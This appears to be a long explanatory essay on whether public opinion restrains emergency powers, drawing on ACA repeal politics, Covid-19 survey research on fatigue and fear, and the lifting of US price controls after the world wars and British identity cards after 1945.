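Support for the Affordable Care Act jumped when repeal became likely, which looks more like a thermostatic response to a threatened cut than a result of people benefiting from the law. If the benefits had been the cause, support should have grown steadily from 2014. The two causes probably worked together, since the threat was easier to see when millions of people had something to lose. The House passed a repeal bill in May 2017 by 217 votes to 213, but the Senate rejected the last version in July by 51 to 49. That December, Congress abolished the penalty for going without insurance, one of the law's least popular parts.

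A public that responds thermostatically can therefore protect an expansion that it earlier opposed. Suppose that people want a policy at 50 and it stands at 60, so they want a little less of it. If opponents propose to return it to its old level of 10, people will side with the status quo, because 10 is 40 points from what they want and 60 is only 10 points away. Campaigners who demand a complete return to life before the crisis can lose even when most people agree that the government has gone too far.

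### Whose wishes do governments follow?

The thermostatic model describes the typical citizen, but politicians may listen to some citizens more than others. In *The Public as Thermostat 2.0*, Van Hauwaert and Romero-Vidal studied income redistribution policies in seven West European countries, dividing the public by household income. They found that opinion and policy responded to each other, but the pattern differed between people with lower and higher incomes.

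The political scientist Martin Gilens examined 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002. He concluded that when rich and poor disagreed, policy was fairly responsive to the well-off and almost unrelated to what people with low and middle incomes wanted. If he is right, a crisis measure that burdened ordinary people could survive their objections indefinitely.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that Gilens's method produced this result. Gilens had looked only at proposals on which the support of two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Some invented figures show how that can mislead:

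| Proposals | Support among the poor | Share that become law |
|---|---|---|
| The rich like them more than the poor do | 30% | 35% |
| The rich like them more than the poor do | 50% | 40% |
| The rich like them less than the poor do | 50% | 25% |
| The rich like them less than the poor do | 70% | 30% |

Both kinds of proposal succeed more often when more poor people support them. But when the two kinds are combined, the success rate falls from 35 to 30 per cent as support among the poor rises from 30 to 70 per cent, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

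Enns finds that policy change reflects what the public as a whole wants, even after allowing for the positions of interest groups, but does not conclude that everyone has equal influence. The preferences of high- and middle-income Americans are so similar, with a correlation of 0.94, that Gilens's data can't show which group politicians were following. *Rich have a slight edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) examined about 3,000 policy proposals in thirty European countries and found that the rich had slightly more influence. Governments therefore seem unlikely to be totally indifferent to ordinary people. But these studies are about whether governments adopt proposals, and a government that adopts popular policies may still be slow to repeal them once the public turns against them.

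### Why repeal is difficult

A veto point is an institution that must agree before policy can change. An American repeal bill has to pass the House and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and then the president has to sign it. If the two chambers and the president each had an independent 70 per cent chance of agreeing, all three would agree only 34 per cent of the time. Their decisions are actually linked, because one party often controls more than one of them. Still, Gilens and Benjamin Page reported in 2014 that even policy changes favoured by 80 per cent of Americans happened only about 43 per cent of the time.

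Veto points make emergency measures especially hard to end, because a president can often adopt one alone, while Congress needs a law to end it. In February 2019, President Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Polls found that most Americans disapproved. Both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency, with 59 of 100 senators in favour, and Trump vetoed their resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the required two thirds. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office, almost two years after it began.

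Under the rules Congress wrote for national emergencies in 1976, it could end one without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled out that kind of procedure in 1983. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes then took many more votes in Congress, though public opinion had played no part in the change.

With a sunset clause, the same obstacles work against the measure's supporters, who must get a renewal bill through both chambers and past the president. Opponents need to block it at only one of those steps. American price controls lapsed this way in the summer of 1946.

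Organised opponents can sometimes force a repeal. Patashnik argues that they need a political opening as well as a motive and the means to mobilise. People are more likely to fight a policy that imposes visible burdens on them or takes away something they already have. Angry opponents achieve little without organisations, money and allies in office. A policy is easier to attack while its beneficiaries are few or have not yet noticed what they gain.

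All of these factors worked against the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which Congress passed in 1988 with large majorities from both parties. The law protected older Americans from very high medical bills, but they had to fund it themselves, and the better-off among them faced a surcharge of up to $800 a year. Many of those better-off people already had similar cover from former employers. The charges also began before some of the main benefits, so people were angry about paying before patients had reason to be grateful. Older voters protested in large numbers, and Congress repealed most of the law in late 1989, less than 18 months after President Reagan signed it.

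Studies of many laws and programmes suggest that ending them depends a good deal on party control. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed the American federal domestic programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. Congress did end programmes, which were once thought permanent, and was more likely to do so when its party balance differed from that of the Congress that had created them. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied repeals since the 1870s and found them most likely when a united party returned to power after a long time in opposition. Neither study is mainly about emergency powers, so their rates of repeal would be a poor guide to whether the next crisis measure will be repealed.

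Their findings suggest which crisis measures are likely to last. If both parties supported a measure, electing a new government doesn't bring in people committed to removing it. There is also no party conflict that might have alerted ordinary voters to it. The 1988 Medicare law had support from both parties too, but it charged a large group of people who vote at high rates. An emergency power can be unpopular for years and still survive if no such group opposes it.

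## Do people turn against emergency measures while the emergency lasts?

The Covid-19 pandemic produced more opinion surveys than any earlier emergency, so it offers the best test of whether the public restrains a government while the danger lasts. If opinion was thermostatic, people who faced the same danger should have wanted fewer new restrictions once their governments had imposed more.

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, most people supported most of the emergency measures. The share of Americans in favour of social distancing fell from 89 per cent in April 2020 to 79 per cent in July but was still 78 per cent in November, according to surveys reviewed in *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* (De Wit, de Ridder and colleagues, 2023). Support extended beyond people who could comfortably work from home. *What do Americans think about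 coronavirus restrictions* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, reports the sociologist David Weakliem's finding that working-class Americans also backed the restrictions.

### Did support wear out?

De Wit and colleagues surveyed 54,010 people in the Netherlands in 12 rounds between April 2020 and May 2021, and found no general decline in support for emergency measures. Respondents rated the measures in force at the time from 1 to 5, and average support stayed above 3 throughout. Hygiene rules, quarantine and masks were the most popular measures, while limits on home visitors and foreign travel were the least popular. Support for rules that restricted social life fell most among younger and better-educated people. The researchers concluded that people were weighing the costs and benefits of each measure.

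The study's design may have made support look steadier than it was. Many participants were volunteers, and 57 per cent were highly educated. The questionnaire also covered each measure only while it was in force, and the wording of the question changed when the rule did. If the government relaxed an unpopular limit on visitors, participants rated the looser limit. Steady support could mean that the Dutch never tired of the rules, or that the government kept adjusting the rules to what people would accept.

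Support for closing national borders fell during 2020. *Explaining Support for Border Closures During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Michel, Manatschal and Green, 2024) draws on a survey of 27,100 people in 11 countries, conducted in four waves between March and December of that year. About 85 per cent agreed with border closures at the start and 68 per cent at the end. Support stayed at around 90 per cent throughout in New Zealand but dropped from 86 to 59 per cent in Austria.

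Yet when Michel and colleagues allowed for the passage of time, stricter travel restrictions were associated with more support for closing borders. They had expected the opposite and interpret the result as self-reinforcing feedback. Governments may instead have tightened travel rules when the public wanted them to. The analysis removes lasting differences between countries, but it can't rule this out.

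Neither the fall nor the link with strictness shows whether opinion was thermostatic. "Closing borders" means the same thing in March and December, whatever the government is doing, so agreement with it reflects the preferred level, P*. The relative preference, R, can fall even while more people come to accept closed borders.

Michel and colleagues asked a question close to R: whether the government's health measures were insufficient, adequate or exaggerated. They used the answers to explain support for border closures, and found that people who thought the measures exaggerated were 20 percentage points less likely to support closed borders than people who thought them adequate. This finding doesn't show whether tighter rules led more people to think the government had gone too far.

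In the United States, party loyalty is another complication. Early in the pandemic, both Republicans and Democrats supported closing businesses, but *What Pessimistic Takes on Americans' Willingness to Fight Covid-19 Get Wrong*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, reports that the partisans who followed politics were the most divided. Some of the later opposition may therefore have come from party leaders' messages rather than experience of the rules.

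### Pandemic fatigue

The best evidence of a reaction against the restrictions comes from *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected 49,116 responses in Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States between September 2020 and July 2021. In each round, about 500 people per country said how much they agreed that they could not keep up with the restrictions much longer. The researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared them with the date, the number of deaths and an Oxford University index of how strict each government's rules were.

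| Change, with the other two held constant | Change in fatigue (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Six more months of pandemic | +5.8 | 4.1 to 7.6 |
| Rules stricter by 25.5 points out of 100 | +3.3 | 1.6 to 5.1 |
| 10.4 more daily deaths per million people | −2.2 | −3.9 to −0.3 |

These are small changes. The British government delayed its first lockdown on the grounds that people would tire of the rules within weeks, but Jørgensen and colleagues found that fatigue built up slowly. They also found no reliable sign that strict rules were less tiring when deaths were high. If fatigue is a form of resistance, that resistance did not disappear when the danger was greatest.

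But people can be tired of the rules and still think them necessary. To see whether fatigue turned people against the measures, the researchers followed some respondents over time, about half of them Danish. People who went from no fatigue to maximum fatigue became 11.6 points more likely to agree that the government's reaction was too extreme, and 8.7 points more supportive of protests. Comparing tired people with others at one point in time gave larger gaps of 39.5 and 27.6 points. Much of that difference probably reflects the kind of person who reports fatigue.

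Fatigue could also recede. In *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues (2023) measured it with six questions about being tired of the rules and of hearing about the virus. In their surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, fatigue rose from October 2020 to March 2021 and fell by September. The pattern was similar when they adjusted for infections, deaths and the strictness of the rules. The vaccination campaigns of 2021 may have helped by giving people an end to look forward to. The survey date explained only about 1.5 per cent of the differences in fatigue between individuals in Denmark and 3 per cent in Germany. Trust in institutions predicted fatigue much better.

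The effect of time does not fit the thermostatic model, in which an unchanged policy has no further effect on R. If people grow tired of unchanged rules, their preferred level of restriction must be falling. In a German experiment that De Wit and colleagues describe, people's acceptance of a lockdown also depended mostly on how long it would last and little on how extensive it was. Such weariness can still check power, since even a moderate measure may become unpopular if it lasts long enough. But it would do little to deter a harsh but brief measure.

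Whether people tire of a measure also depends on how much it burdens them. De Wit and colleagues report that in 14 countries, mask-wearing increased during 2020 while people became less careful about avoiding gatherings, though they later recovered some of that caution. Wearing a mask is a minor nuisance compared with staying away from friends. People might never tire of a power that requires nothing of them from day to day, such as the collection of their phone records.

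### Strict rules as a sign of danger

Most people can't judge an epidemic for themselves, so they may take the government's response as evidence of how bad it is. Foad, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *The limitations of polling data in understanding public support*, surveyed 212 people in Britain in June 2020, and 150 of them again in December. Participants rated their agreement, from −5 to +5, with statements such as "I know Covid-19 is serious because there are no lockdowns for other illnesses" (paraphrased). Average agreement with such statements was 3.0 in June and 2.6 in December.

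People who agreed more strongly also supported the lockdown more, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.70. Support depended on how dangerous people thought the virus was for the country, while the danger they saw to themselves and their families made no reliable difference.

A government's response can weaken or even reverse the thermostat if it shapes how much danger people see. Suppose a government tightens its rules by 20 points on some scale, and people conclude that the situation must be worse than they had thought. If they now want 15 points more restriction than before, R falls by only 5. If they want 25 points more, R rises by 5, and the public wants still stricter rules. When the government lifts rules, people may conclude that the danger has passed and stop wanting them.

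Foad and colleagues warn that government policy and public opinion could sustain each other in this way. They note that approval of the Swedish government, which imposed milder rules, followed a similar course to that of other Western European governments.

They acknowledge that their data can't confirm the mechanism. The sample was small, and their statements combined the idea that the virus was serious with the idea that the lockdown showed it. Someone who was frightened for other reasons, and supported the lockdown because of that fear, might well have agreed with both. A better test would change what people knew about the rules and then measure how dangerous they thought the virus was.

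The survey is more persuasive about what ordinary polls miss. People who supported the lockdown thought, on average, that its benefits justified the harm to social relations but not the harm to individuals and to society. A poll about the lockdown's benefits and a poll about its harms could therefore have given opposite impressions of public opinion. Support for most measures also weakened between June and December, especially for the harshest, such as restricting attendance at funerals.

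### How fear changes what people will accept

The largest study of the pandemic's effect on attitudes to freedom is *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), which draws on about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. At the start of the pandemic, an average of 77 per cent of respondents were willing to sacrifice some civil liberties, though the share ranged from 42 per cent in Japan to 83 per cent in China. In every country, people with lower incomes or less education were less willing to do so.

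Alsan and colleagues tested whether fear caused this willingness. They first used weekly deaths in each region as a source of changes in people's worry about health, adjusting for the strictness of local rules. A fairly large rise in worry (one standard deviation) made people 10.5 percentage points more willing to give up their own rights, 12.9 points more willing to weaken privacy protections, and 17.4 points more willing to sacrifice a free press.

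They then ran an experiment in seven countries in March and April 2020. Half of the 13,352 respondents saw information about what would happen if the virus spread unchecked, including photographs of overwhelmed hospitals. The same increase in worry, this time caused by the information, raised willingness to sacrifice rights by 16 points and willingness to download a contact-tracing app by 22 points. Because the information was assigned at random, this is strong evidence that fear raises the level of restriction people prefer.

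In the 2020 version of the paper, Alsan and colleagues report that a given change in perceived risk altered people's willingness to accept restrictions by about the same amount throughout the study's first months. If people became less willing, the more likely reason is that they were less afraid, not that fear affected them less. The Loop's *Coronavirus fatigue is the biggest threat to Germany's success story* describes declining fear of infection among supporters of several German parties, although most respondents had not changed their view.

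Most people also expected their views on restrictions to change with the danger. In *Risk perception, but also political orientation, modulate behavioral response to COVID-19*, a survey of about 2,900 people, 67 per cent said they would want more restrictions if cases kept rising, and 30 per cent were against any increase. The question was hypothetical, however.

The border study seems to conflict with this, because Michel and colleagues found that cases and deaths had no reliable effect on support for closures. But people who were more afraid of the virus supported closures more. Perhaps national statistics were a poor measure of how much danger people felt, particularly since the figures rose and fell over a few weeks and the survey took place only four times.

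A second experiment comes closer to isolating a reaction to government power. In *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues told some of 8,206 people in five Western democracies how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. Those who were told this became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried that the losses would last. The information did not make them more supportive of democratic procedures in general.

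People in this experiment reacted against a description of far-reaching measures while the epidemic around them stayed the same. But they were reacting to foreign governments, and the experiment did not change the rules they lived under. The result suggests that people can come to accept less restriction after seeing where it might lead. That is a change in P*, so it would add to a thermostatic response at home.

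### The surge of trust and its decay

People often rally to their leaders early in a crisis, which may make them slower to object. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* (Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen, 2023) reviews several studies that found such a surge in spring 2020. In Germany, trust rose more where the health threat was worse, but the increase depended little on the policies adopted. Trust in the Austrian government returned almost to normal within a few months. The surge in France was much smaller, possibly because the response there was more polarised. If these cases are typical, a government can count on unusual goodwill for only months.

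Bor and colleagues surveyed people in Denmark, Hungary, Italy and the United States in April, June and December 2020, starting with 6,131 people. They combined satisfaction with the political system, views of how democratic the country was, support for democracy and national pride into a single measure of support. In April, support was already 0.26 standard deviations lower than in surveys from 2017 and 2018, and by December the gap had grown to 0.37. The first fall could have happened before the pandemic, so the later fall of 0.11 standard deviations is better evidence of the crisis's effect.

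They also found that when a person's sense of the burden of the crisis rose by a large but realistic amount, that person's support for the political system fell by 3 to 4 points out of 100. But people whose support had fallen were also more likely to feel a heavier burden in the next survey, so falling support may have made the crisis harder to bear. The burden included illness, lost income and loneliness as well as a loss of control over one's life, so these results don't show that people wanted fewer restrictions.

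People who came to feel more powerless during the crisis, or to find less meaning in life, became slightly less opposed to state surveillance. An emergency can therefore lower people's opinion of their political system without making them more protective of their privacy.

Discontent did not often become backlash either. In *The psychological burden of the COVID-19 pandemic is associated with anti-systemic attitudes*, Bartusevičius, Bor and colleagues (2021) found that people who felt more burdened by the pandemic were more hostile to the system and more inclined towards political violence. But few people reported any violent intentions, and the link between burden and peaceful activism was less certain.

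### How much was a reaction to policy?

None of these studies properly tested the thermostatic model. That would require asking people whether they wanted more or less restriction than they had, and seeing how their answers changed when the rules tightened but the danger did not.

| What people judged | Study | What the answers mostly measure |
|---|---|---|
| Closing borders | Michel and colleagues | Preferred level (P*) |
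| Giving up rights for public health | Alsan and colleagues | Preferred level (P*) |
| Whether they could keep up with the rules | Jørgensen and colleagues | Strain |
| Whether the government's reaction was too extreme | Jørgensen and colleagues | Relative preference (R) |
| How well the political system was working | Bor and colleagues | Satisfaction with the system |

Jørgensen's question about an extreme reaction is the closest available measure, but the researchers used it to study the effects of fatigue, not of strictness. Combining their results gives a rough estimate of the effect that strictness has through fatigue. Tightening the rules by 25.5 points raised fatigue by 3.3 points. Agreement that the government had gone too far rose by 11.6 points when fatigue went from none to the maximum. Multiplying the two (3.3 × 0.116) gives an increase in agreement of about 0.4 points out of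 100. Replacing 11.6 with the larger figure of 39.5, which probably exaggerates the effect of fatigue, gives an increase of only 1.3 points.

Strict rules could also turn people against the government without tiring them, for example by closing their businesses or offending their principles, so the full reaction may have been larger. But if it had been nearly as strong as Wlezien's estimate for American defence spending, majority support for most measures would probably have ended sooner, unless fear had made people want stricter rules almost as fast as governments imposed them.

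That exception is a serious possibility, because governments usually tightened the rules when infections rose, which also frightened people. Researchers can adjust for deaths, but deaths are only a rough measure of fear, and if Foad and colleagues are right, the rules themselves add to it. Over the same months, people in every country also grew weary, treatments improved and vaccines eventually arrived.

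According to *Evaluating public opinions*, people in China first wanted strict measures and later increasingly wanted them eased. By then they had lived with the restrictions for a long time, and the Omicron variant was spreading more easily but killing a smaller share of the people it infected. The shift could therefore reflect a thermostatic reaction to the restrictions, less fear of the virus, or both.

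The evidence for the effect of fear is the strongest, because it includes a large experiment as well as changes in regional deaths. The evidence for weariness is the next strongest. Weariness appeared in several countries even when researchers accounted for deaths and the strictness of the rules, though it developed slowly and was partly reversible. People probably also reacted against the strictness of the rules, but the surveys can't be used to estimate reliably how much this contributed. While the danger lasted, this reaction was not enough to turn most people against most of the measures.

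## Why were wartime controls removed after 1918 and 1945?

Wars, unlike the pandemic, have a known date when the fighting stops, and governments then have to justify any controls they keep. By the end of the world wars, the American and British governments were setting prices and running industries, and Britain had registered its whole population. Some of those powers ended within weeks, while others lasted almost nine years.

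### The United States after 1918

The War Industries Board, created in July 1917, decided the order in which American factories filled their contracts and set the prices of materials such as steel and rubber. According to the economic historian Hugh Rockoff, it operated for only sixteen months, because it began to shut down as soon as the war ended in November 1918.

There were no national opinion polls in 1918, so the best evidence about the public comes from Bernard Baruch, the investor who chaired the War Industries Board. *Price Controls, Politics, and the Perils of Policy by Analogy* (1996) quotes him telling a colleague that the board was "a dead cock in the pit". He said the wartime spirit of sacrifice was gone, along with the government's vast purchasing power, the board's scant legal authority and public support.

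Baruch was guessing about the public, and his other reasons for closing the board would probably have been enough. Factories obeyed the board partly because the government was their biggest customer. Army and navy spending then fell from $8.6 billion in 1918 to $2.1 billion in 1920, by Rockoff's figures. President Wilson had also done little to prepare for peace, so the board had no plan to carry out.

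The railways took longer to return to private control. The government had taken them over in December 1917 to clear congestion that was holding up coal and war goods, though private companies still owned the lines. Tolley-Stokes's *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* describes a system of 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers. In March 1918 Congress passed a law requiring the government to hand back control within 21 months of the end of the war.

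By then, federal control had defenders. Railway workers had won higher wages and union rights under it, and their unions lobbied for nationalisation. William McAdoo, who ran the system, was willing to extend federal control for five years. His critics pointed to a deficit of nearly $1.7 billion. Congress debated the issue for 16 months before returning the railways on 1 March 1920.

Counted from the armistice, the 21 months would have ended in August 1920, so the deadline did not determine the exact day of return. Like any sunset clause, it made return the default. Keeping federal control would have required a new law, and the unions' support was not enough to win one.

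Congress only partly restored the railways' old position. It guaranteed the companies' profits for six months and let them share facilities and make traffic agreements that antitrust law had banned. Some of Baruch's ideas from the War Industries Board also reappeared in the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which is consistent with a ratchet effect.

### A popular control that was already shrinking

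Prices rose about another 31 per cent between 1918 and 1920. Truman's officials remembered this when Japan surrendered in August 1945, months earlier than most of them had expected. They disagreed about whether price controls would help or hinder the return to a peacetime economy.

The US government removed production controls first. The War Production Board, which had directed materials to war industries, quickly lifted most of its orders. Bernstein (1965), in *The Removal of War Production Board Controls on Business, 1944–1946*, notes that seven business organisations applauded. He found no general poll from 1945 asking what the public thought, so the government may have acted without knowing whether people wanted the controls removed.

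Pollsters did ask about price control, and the answers were clear. Jackson (1946), in *The Quarter's Polls*, compiled the results of Gallup's surveys:

| Question | August 1945 | October 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all price ceilings now? | 16% approved, 74% disapproved | 21% approved, 72% disapproved |
| Remove wage ceilings now? | 25% approved, 62% disapproved | 30% approved, 58% disapproved |
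| Keep both price and wage control, or end both? | 77% keep, 18% end | 67% keep, 21% end |

These figures do not mean that Americans were content with the Office of Price Administration. In May 1945, Truman defended it against "much criticism in recent weeks" (Truman Library, 1945). The poll questions also offered an all-or-nothing choice, so someone who wanted half as many controls might still have opposed removing them all.

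A large majority supported price control, but it was not much on people's minds and was not yet likely to decide many votes. When Gallup asked in October 1945 about the country's most important problem for the coming year, 42 per cent named jobs, 32 per cent strikes and only 2 per cent food shortages.

The Office of Price Administration was meanwhile removing price ceilings in an orderly way as shortages ended. It suspended a ceiling when supply seemed large enough to keep the price down without one, and removed it permanently if the price then held steady. Its *Seventeenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended March 31, 1946* (1946) records 566 products released from control in the seven months after victory over Japan, about 60 per cent of them permanently.

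Business groups wanted controls removed much faster. In November 1945 representatives of the National Association of Manufacturers asked Congress to end all price controls by 15 February. An opponent of the proposal reminded confectioners in a speech that coconut had quadrupled in price since its release from controls about thirty days earlier (FRASER archive, Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis).

### The summer without controls

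The price control law was due to expire on 30 June 1946, and Truman had been asking Congress to renew it since the previous autumn. In the spring the House passed a renewal with so many exceptions that the people "had screamed", TIME reported, but members went home for the recess and did not change their minds. A newspaper archived in Utah Digital Newspapers reported that senators' mail ran about 25 to 1 in favour of renewing the law without crippling amendments, but the Senate passed an even weaker bill.

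The final bill included an amendment by Senator Robert Taft, an Ohio Republican, that entitled manufacturers to prices based on their 1941 profits plus cost increases since then. Truman vetoed the bill on 29 June, telling Congress that the choice lay between "inflation with a statute and inflation without one" (Truman Library, 1946). Taft replied that the bill gave the president full power to prevent speculative price rises, and that Truman had chosen to risk chaos.

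The House upheld the veto. Senators then tried to extend the old law for a short time, which required unanimous consent, and Senator O'Daniel of Texas objected. Polls had shown a large majority for keeping the controls, but by TIME's account his objection was enough to let them lapse.

Truman asked the public by radio to put pressure on Congress, and the White House reported that telegrams were running 50 to 1 in his favour. The ratio exaggerates the strength of opinion because he had asked for this pressure, but polls also favoured his position. Food prices were climbing fast, and Gunther Stein (1946), reporting from New York for the Spectator, thought the public mood threatened congressmen of both parties who had helped to end the controls.

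This fits a thermostatic response, but the price rises could also have increased the amount of control people preferred. Either effect would make people want more control than they had, and nobody ran a poll that could separate the two.

Congress restored price control on 25 July, after 25 days without it. Truman signed the law "with reluctance", according to TIME. Public pressure had helped to bring the law back but did not determine its terms. U.S. Congress' *Extending the effective period of the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942* (1946) set a new expiry date of 30 June 1947. Congress also kept meat free of control until at least 20 August and let a three-member Price Decontrol Board decide what happened next. On 20 August the board put meat back under control, but it refused to do the same for milk, butter and cheese.

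### The meat shortage

During the weeks without price ceilings, farmers rushed cattle to slaughter while prices were high. Many of the animals were underweight and would normally have gone to market in the autumn. Stein estimated that Americans ate three to four months' normal supply of meat in two months. When the ceilings returned, meat disappeared from the shops.

The historian Meg Jacobs, interviewed in BackStory's *Where's the Beef?*, says that slaughter was 80 per cent lower than a year earlier. In New York nine out of ten butchers' shops were closed at one point, and TIME's *Everybody's Poison* reported official estimates that one in five of the shops still open charged more than the legal price. Some hospitals served horsemeat. Businesses ran newspaper advertisements telling readers who wanted roast beef to support abolishing the Office of Price Administration.

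The shortage was small for the year as a whole. In its market report *The Livestock and Wool Situation* (1946), USDA forecast that meat production would be about a billion pounds, or roughly 4 per cent, below the 22.9 billion of 1945. Most of the reduction came in September and early October, in the weeks before an election, when the country still had cattle but very few were reaching the slaughterhouses.

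Truman at first refused to lift the price ceilings. On 26 September, the day his party's executive committee called for action to increase the supply of meat, he told a news conference that lifting them would make matters worse in the long run (transcript, American Presidency Project). The committee's members eventually backed him, but TIME's *The Politics of Meat* describes them going home glumly, hoping that some meat would appear before polling day.

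A Gallup poll of 5 October 1946 was the first to show that less than half of Americans favoured keeping price controls, according to *Price Controls, Politics, and the Perils of Policy by Analogy*. That month, TIME reported another Gallup finding, that 53 per cent wanted controls taken off meat.

On 14 October 1946, Truman announced that he was lifting price controls on meat. In the broadcast, he explained why he had rejected the alternatives (Truman Library, 1946). He said a temporary suspension would bring a glut and then another famine, while higher ceilings would only encourage farmers to wait for prices to rise again. Seizing the packing houses would not help because they were empty. The government had given "long and serious consideration" to seizing cattle on the farms, but decided that this was impracticable because the herds were scattered across the country.

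The Republicans campaigned on the slogan "Had Enough?" and won both houses of Congress on 5 November. Four days later Truman ended most of the remaining controls.

### Did voters turn against control, or did sellers make it fail?

One explanation is that Americans had tired of price controls and politicians followed public opinion. The order of events supports part of this explanation. Truman resisted lifting controls in September, then gave way in October, nine days after Gallup found that support for them had fallen below half. With an election approaching, public opinion very probably affected the timing of his decision.

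The other explanation is that sellers fought the renewal of the law, Congress weakened it, and producers then held back their goods until the public blamed the controls for the empty shops. Truman's statement of 9 November (Truman Library) includes both explanations, citing lost popular support and sellers "whose motive is deliberately to force decontrol".

It is less clear how deliberate the withholding was. Stein described a strike by packers and farmers, and claimed that the packers were hoarding large quantities of meat in freezing plants. But the economic journalist Henry Hazlitt wrote in *Meat and the Speed of Decontrol* that the amount of meat in storage on 1 October was the lowest in 30 years. If he was right, most of the missing meat was still on farms as live animals. In September, Truman had offered mostly innocent explanations, including the summer glut, a drought in the Southwest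 and a large corn crop that made it profitable to fatten animals for longer. Asked about an organised strike, he said he knew of none, but thought it "entirely possible" that cattle raisers were deliberately holding animals back.

Farmers did not need to conspire. Suppose a steer sells for $200 under the ceiling and would sell for $260 without it, and that keeping the animal for another month costs the farmer $10. If p is the chance that the ceiling goes within the month, the average gain from waiting is:

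p × $60 − $10

A farmer can expect to earn more by waiting to sell if p, the chance of decontrol, is greater than one in six. These numbers are invented, but by October many congressional candidates had promised to vote against price control, and a farmer could reasonably have thought the chance was much higher. Each farmer who waited made the shortage worse, which made decontrol more likely and gave other farmers a reason to wait. Lobbying against a control can therefore weaken it before any law changes, because sellers stop acting as if it will last.

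Hazlitt thought that price control had caused the shortage, and that Truman had in effect admitted this by lifting it. Economists have long argued that a price held below its market level encourages people to buy more and producers to sell less. But the ceilings had also been in place during the war, when, according to Jacobs, Americans ate more meat per head than before, with the largest gains among the poor. Sellers then had little reason to expect the ceilings to end soon, and rationing limited what each household could buy. The government stopped rationing meat in late 1945, so in 1946 it was trying to hold prices down without limiting demand.

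The polls are also hard to reconcile with a simple reaction against too much government. If people had objected to the amount of control, they should have objected most in 1945, when controls were most extensive. By October 1946 the government had lifted controls on wages and hundreds of products, and Congress had weakened the remaining controls. The policy level (P) had fallen, so a thermostatic public whose preferred level (P*) stayed the same would have been more willing to keep the remaining controls. Support for keeping them fell instead, which suggests that P* had dropped even faster than P.

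Relief that the danger had passed only partly explains the drop in P*. Many shortages were easing, but inflation was much worse than in 1945. According to Gallup, annual inflation rose from 2.2 per cent in January 1946 to 18.1 per cent at the end of the year. People judged controls by their results. In July they had demanded that controls return because prices were soaring without them, and they later seem to have wanted less control because it no longer gave them affordable meat.

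The second explanation therefore fits the sequence of events better. A large majority wanted controls in 1945, Congress weakened them against the apparent wishes of the public, and majority support disappeared only after the weakened controls had failed. Public opinion helped end price control, but producers and their allies in Congress had done much to change that opinion.

Even during the postwar inflation, many people were unsure whom to blame for higher prices. When Gallup asked, 13 per cent named the American public, 12 per cent the Office of Price Administration, 11 per cent big business and 11 per cent government officials.

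### How much did the election matter?

The election result came too late to explain the release of meat from price control, but it might explain the decision of 9 November. The Press doubted this, reasoning that only a Democratic landslide could have saved price control. Even with a nominal majority, Truman would have faced conservative Democrats voting with the Republicans, as they had in the summer. The paper also thought the July law was so defective that the system would almost certainly break down anyway.

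This argument about the election result is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out that Truman feared the result. *The 'Beefsteak Election'* (Rude, 2016) recounts that Connecticut's representatives in the House wrote to him in September that people would talk about nothing but meat. It also quotes a speech he drafted but never gave, in which he accused Americans of deserting their president for "a piece of beef". He plainly felt that the voters had forced him to act.

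Price control was only one issue in the election, however. Truman's conflicts with the unions and growing fear of communism also hurt him, and Smithsonian Magazine's *New Faces of 1946* describes shortages of many other goods and block-long bread lines in Illinois.

Truman kept rent control, although it was run by the same agency as meat control and faced the same voters in the same month. If Americans had turned against wartime control in general, rent control should have been as vulnerable as meat control. But the housing shortage had not eased, and a landlord could not keep an occupied flat off the market for a month as a farmer could keep back a steer. Tenants had also seen what might happen without controls during the July lapse, when many landlords sent notices of increases and complaints in Des Moines mentioned rises of 35 per cent. New York's Republican governor, Thomas Dewey, immediately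 used a state law to keep rents down.

The Office of Price Administration closed on 29 May 1947, after Truman moved most of its work to a new Office of Temporary Controls in December 1946, according to EBSCO's *Office of Price Administration*. Other bodies continued federal rent control into the 1950s.

### Identity cards in Britain

Britain introduced identity cards in September 1939, when Parliament passed the National Registration Act. The government wanted a register of the population for conscription, security and rationing. The act had no fixed end date. It was to remain in force until the government, which was using the register, formally declared the emergency over.

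After the war, the threat that had justified identity cards was gone, but officials had become used to having them and found new uses for them. Post offices asked for the cards when people withdrew savings, the new National Health Service drew on the register, and police officers routinely demanded cards from people they stopped. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using the records.

In December 1950 a policeman, Harold Muckle, stopped a motorist named Clarence Willcock in north London and asked for his identity card. Willcock, a Liberal who objected to the cards on principle, refused to show it. He argued in court that the National Registration Act had lapsed because the emergency was over. In Willcock v Muckle, decided in June 1951, the High Court ruled against him because the government had never made the declaration that would end the act. But Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, criticised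 the police for routinely demanding cards. He said that Parliament had passed the law for wartime security, and that using it for other purposes turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers.

The ruling left identity cards in force but gave their opponents a good deal of publicity. Liberals and the British Housewives' League, formed in 1945 to protest against rationing and shortages, campaigned for abolition. The Labour government kept the cards. The Conservatives won the October 1951 election after promising fewer controls, and abolished the cards in February 1952.

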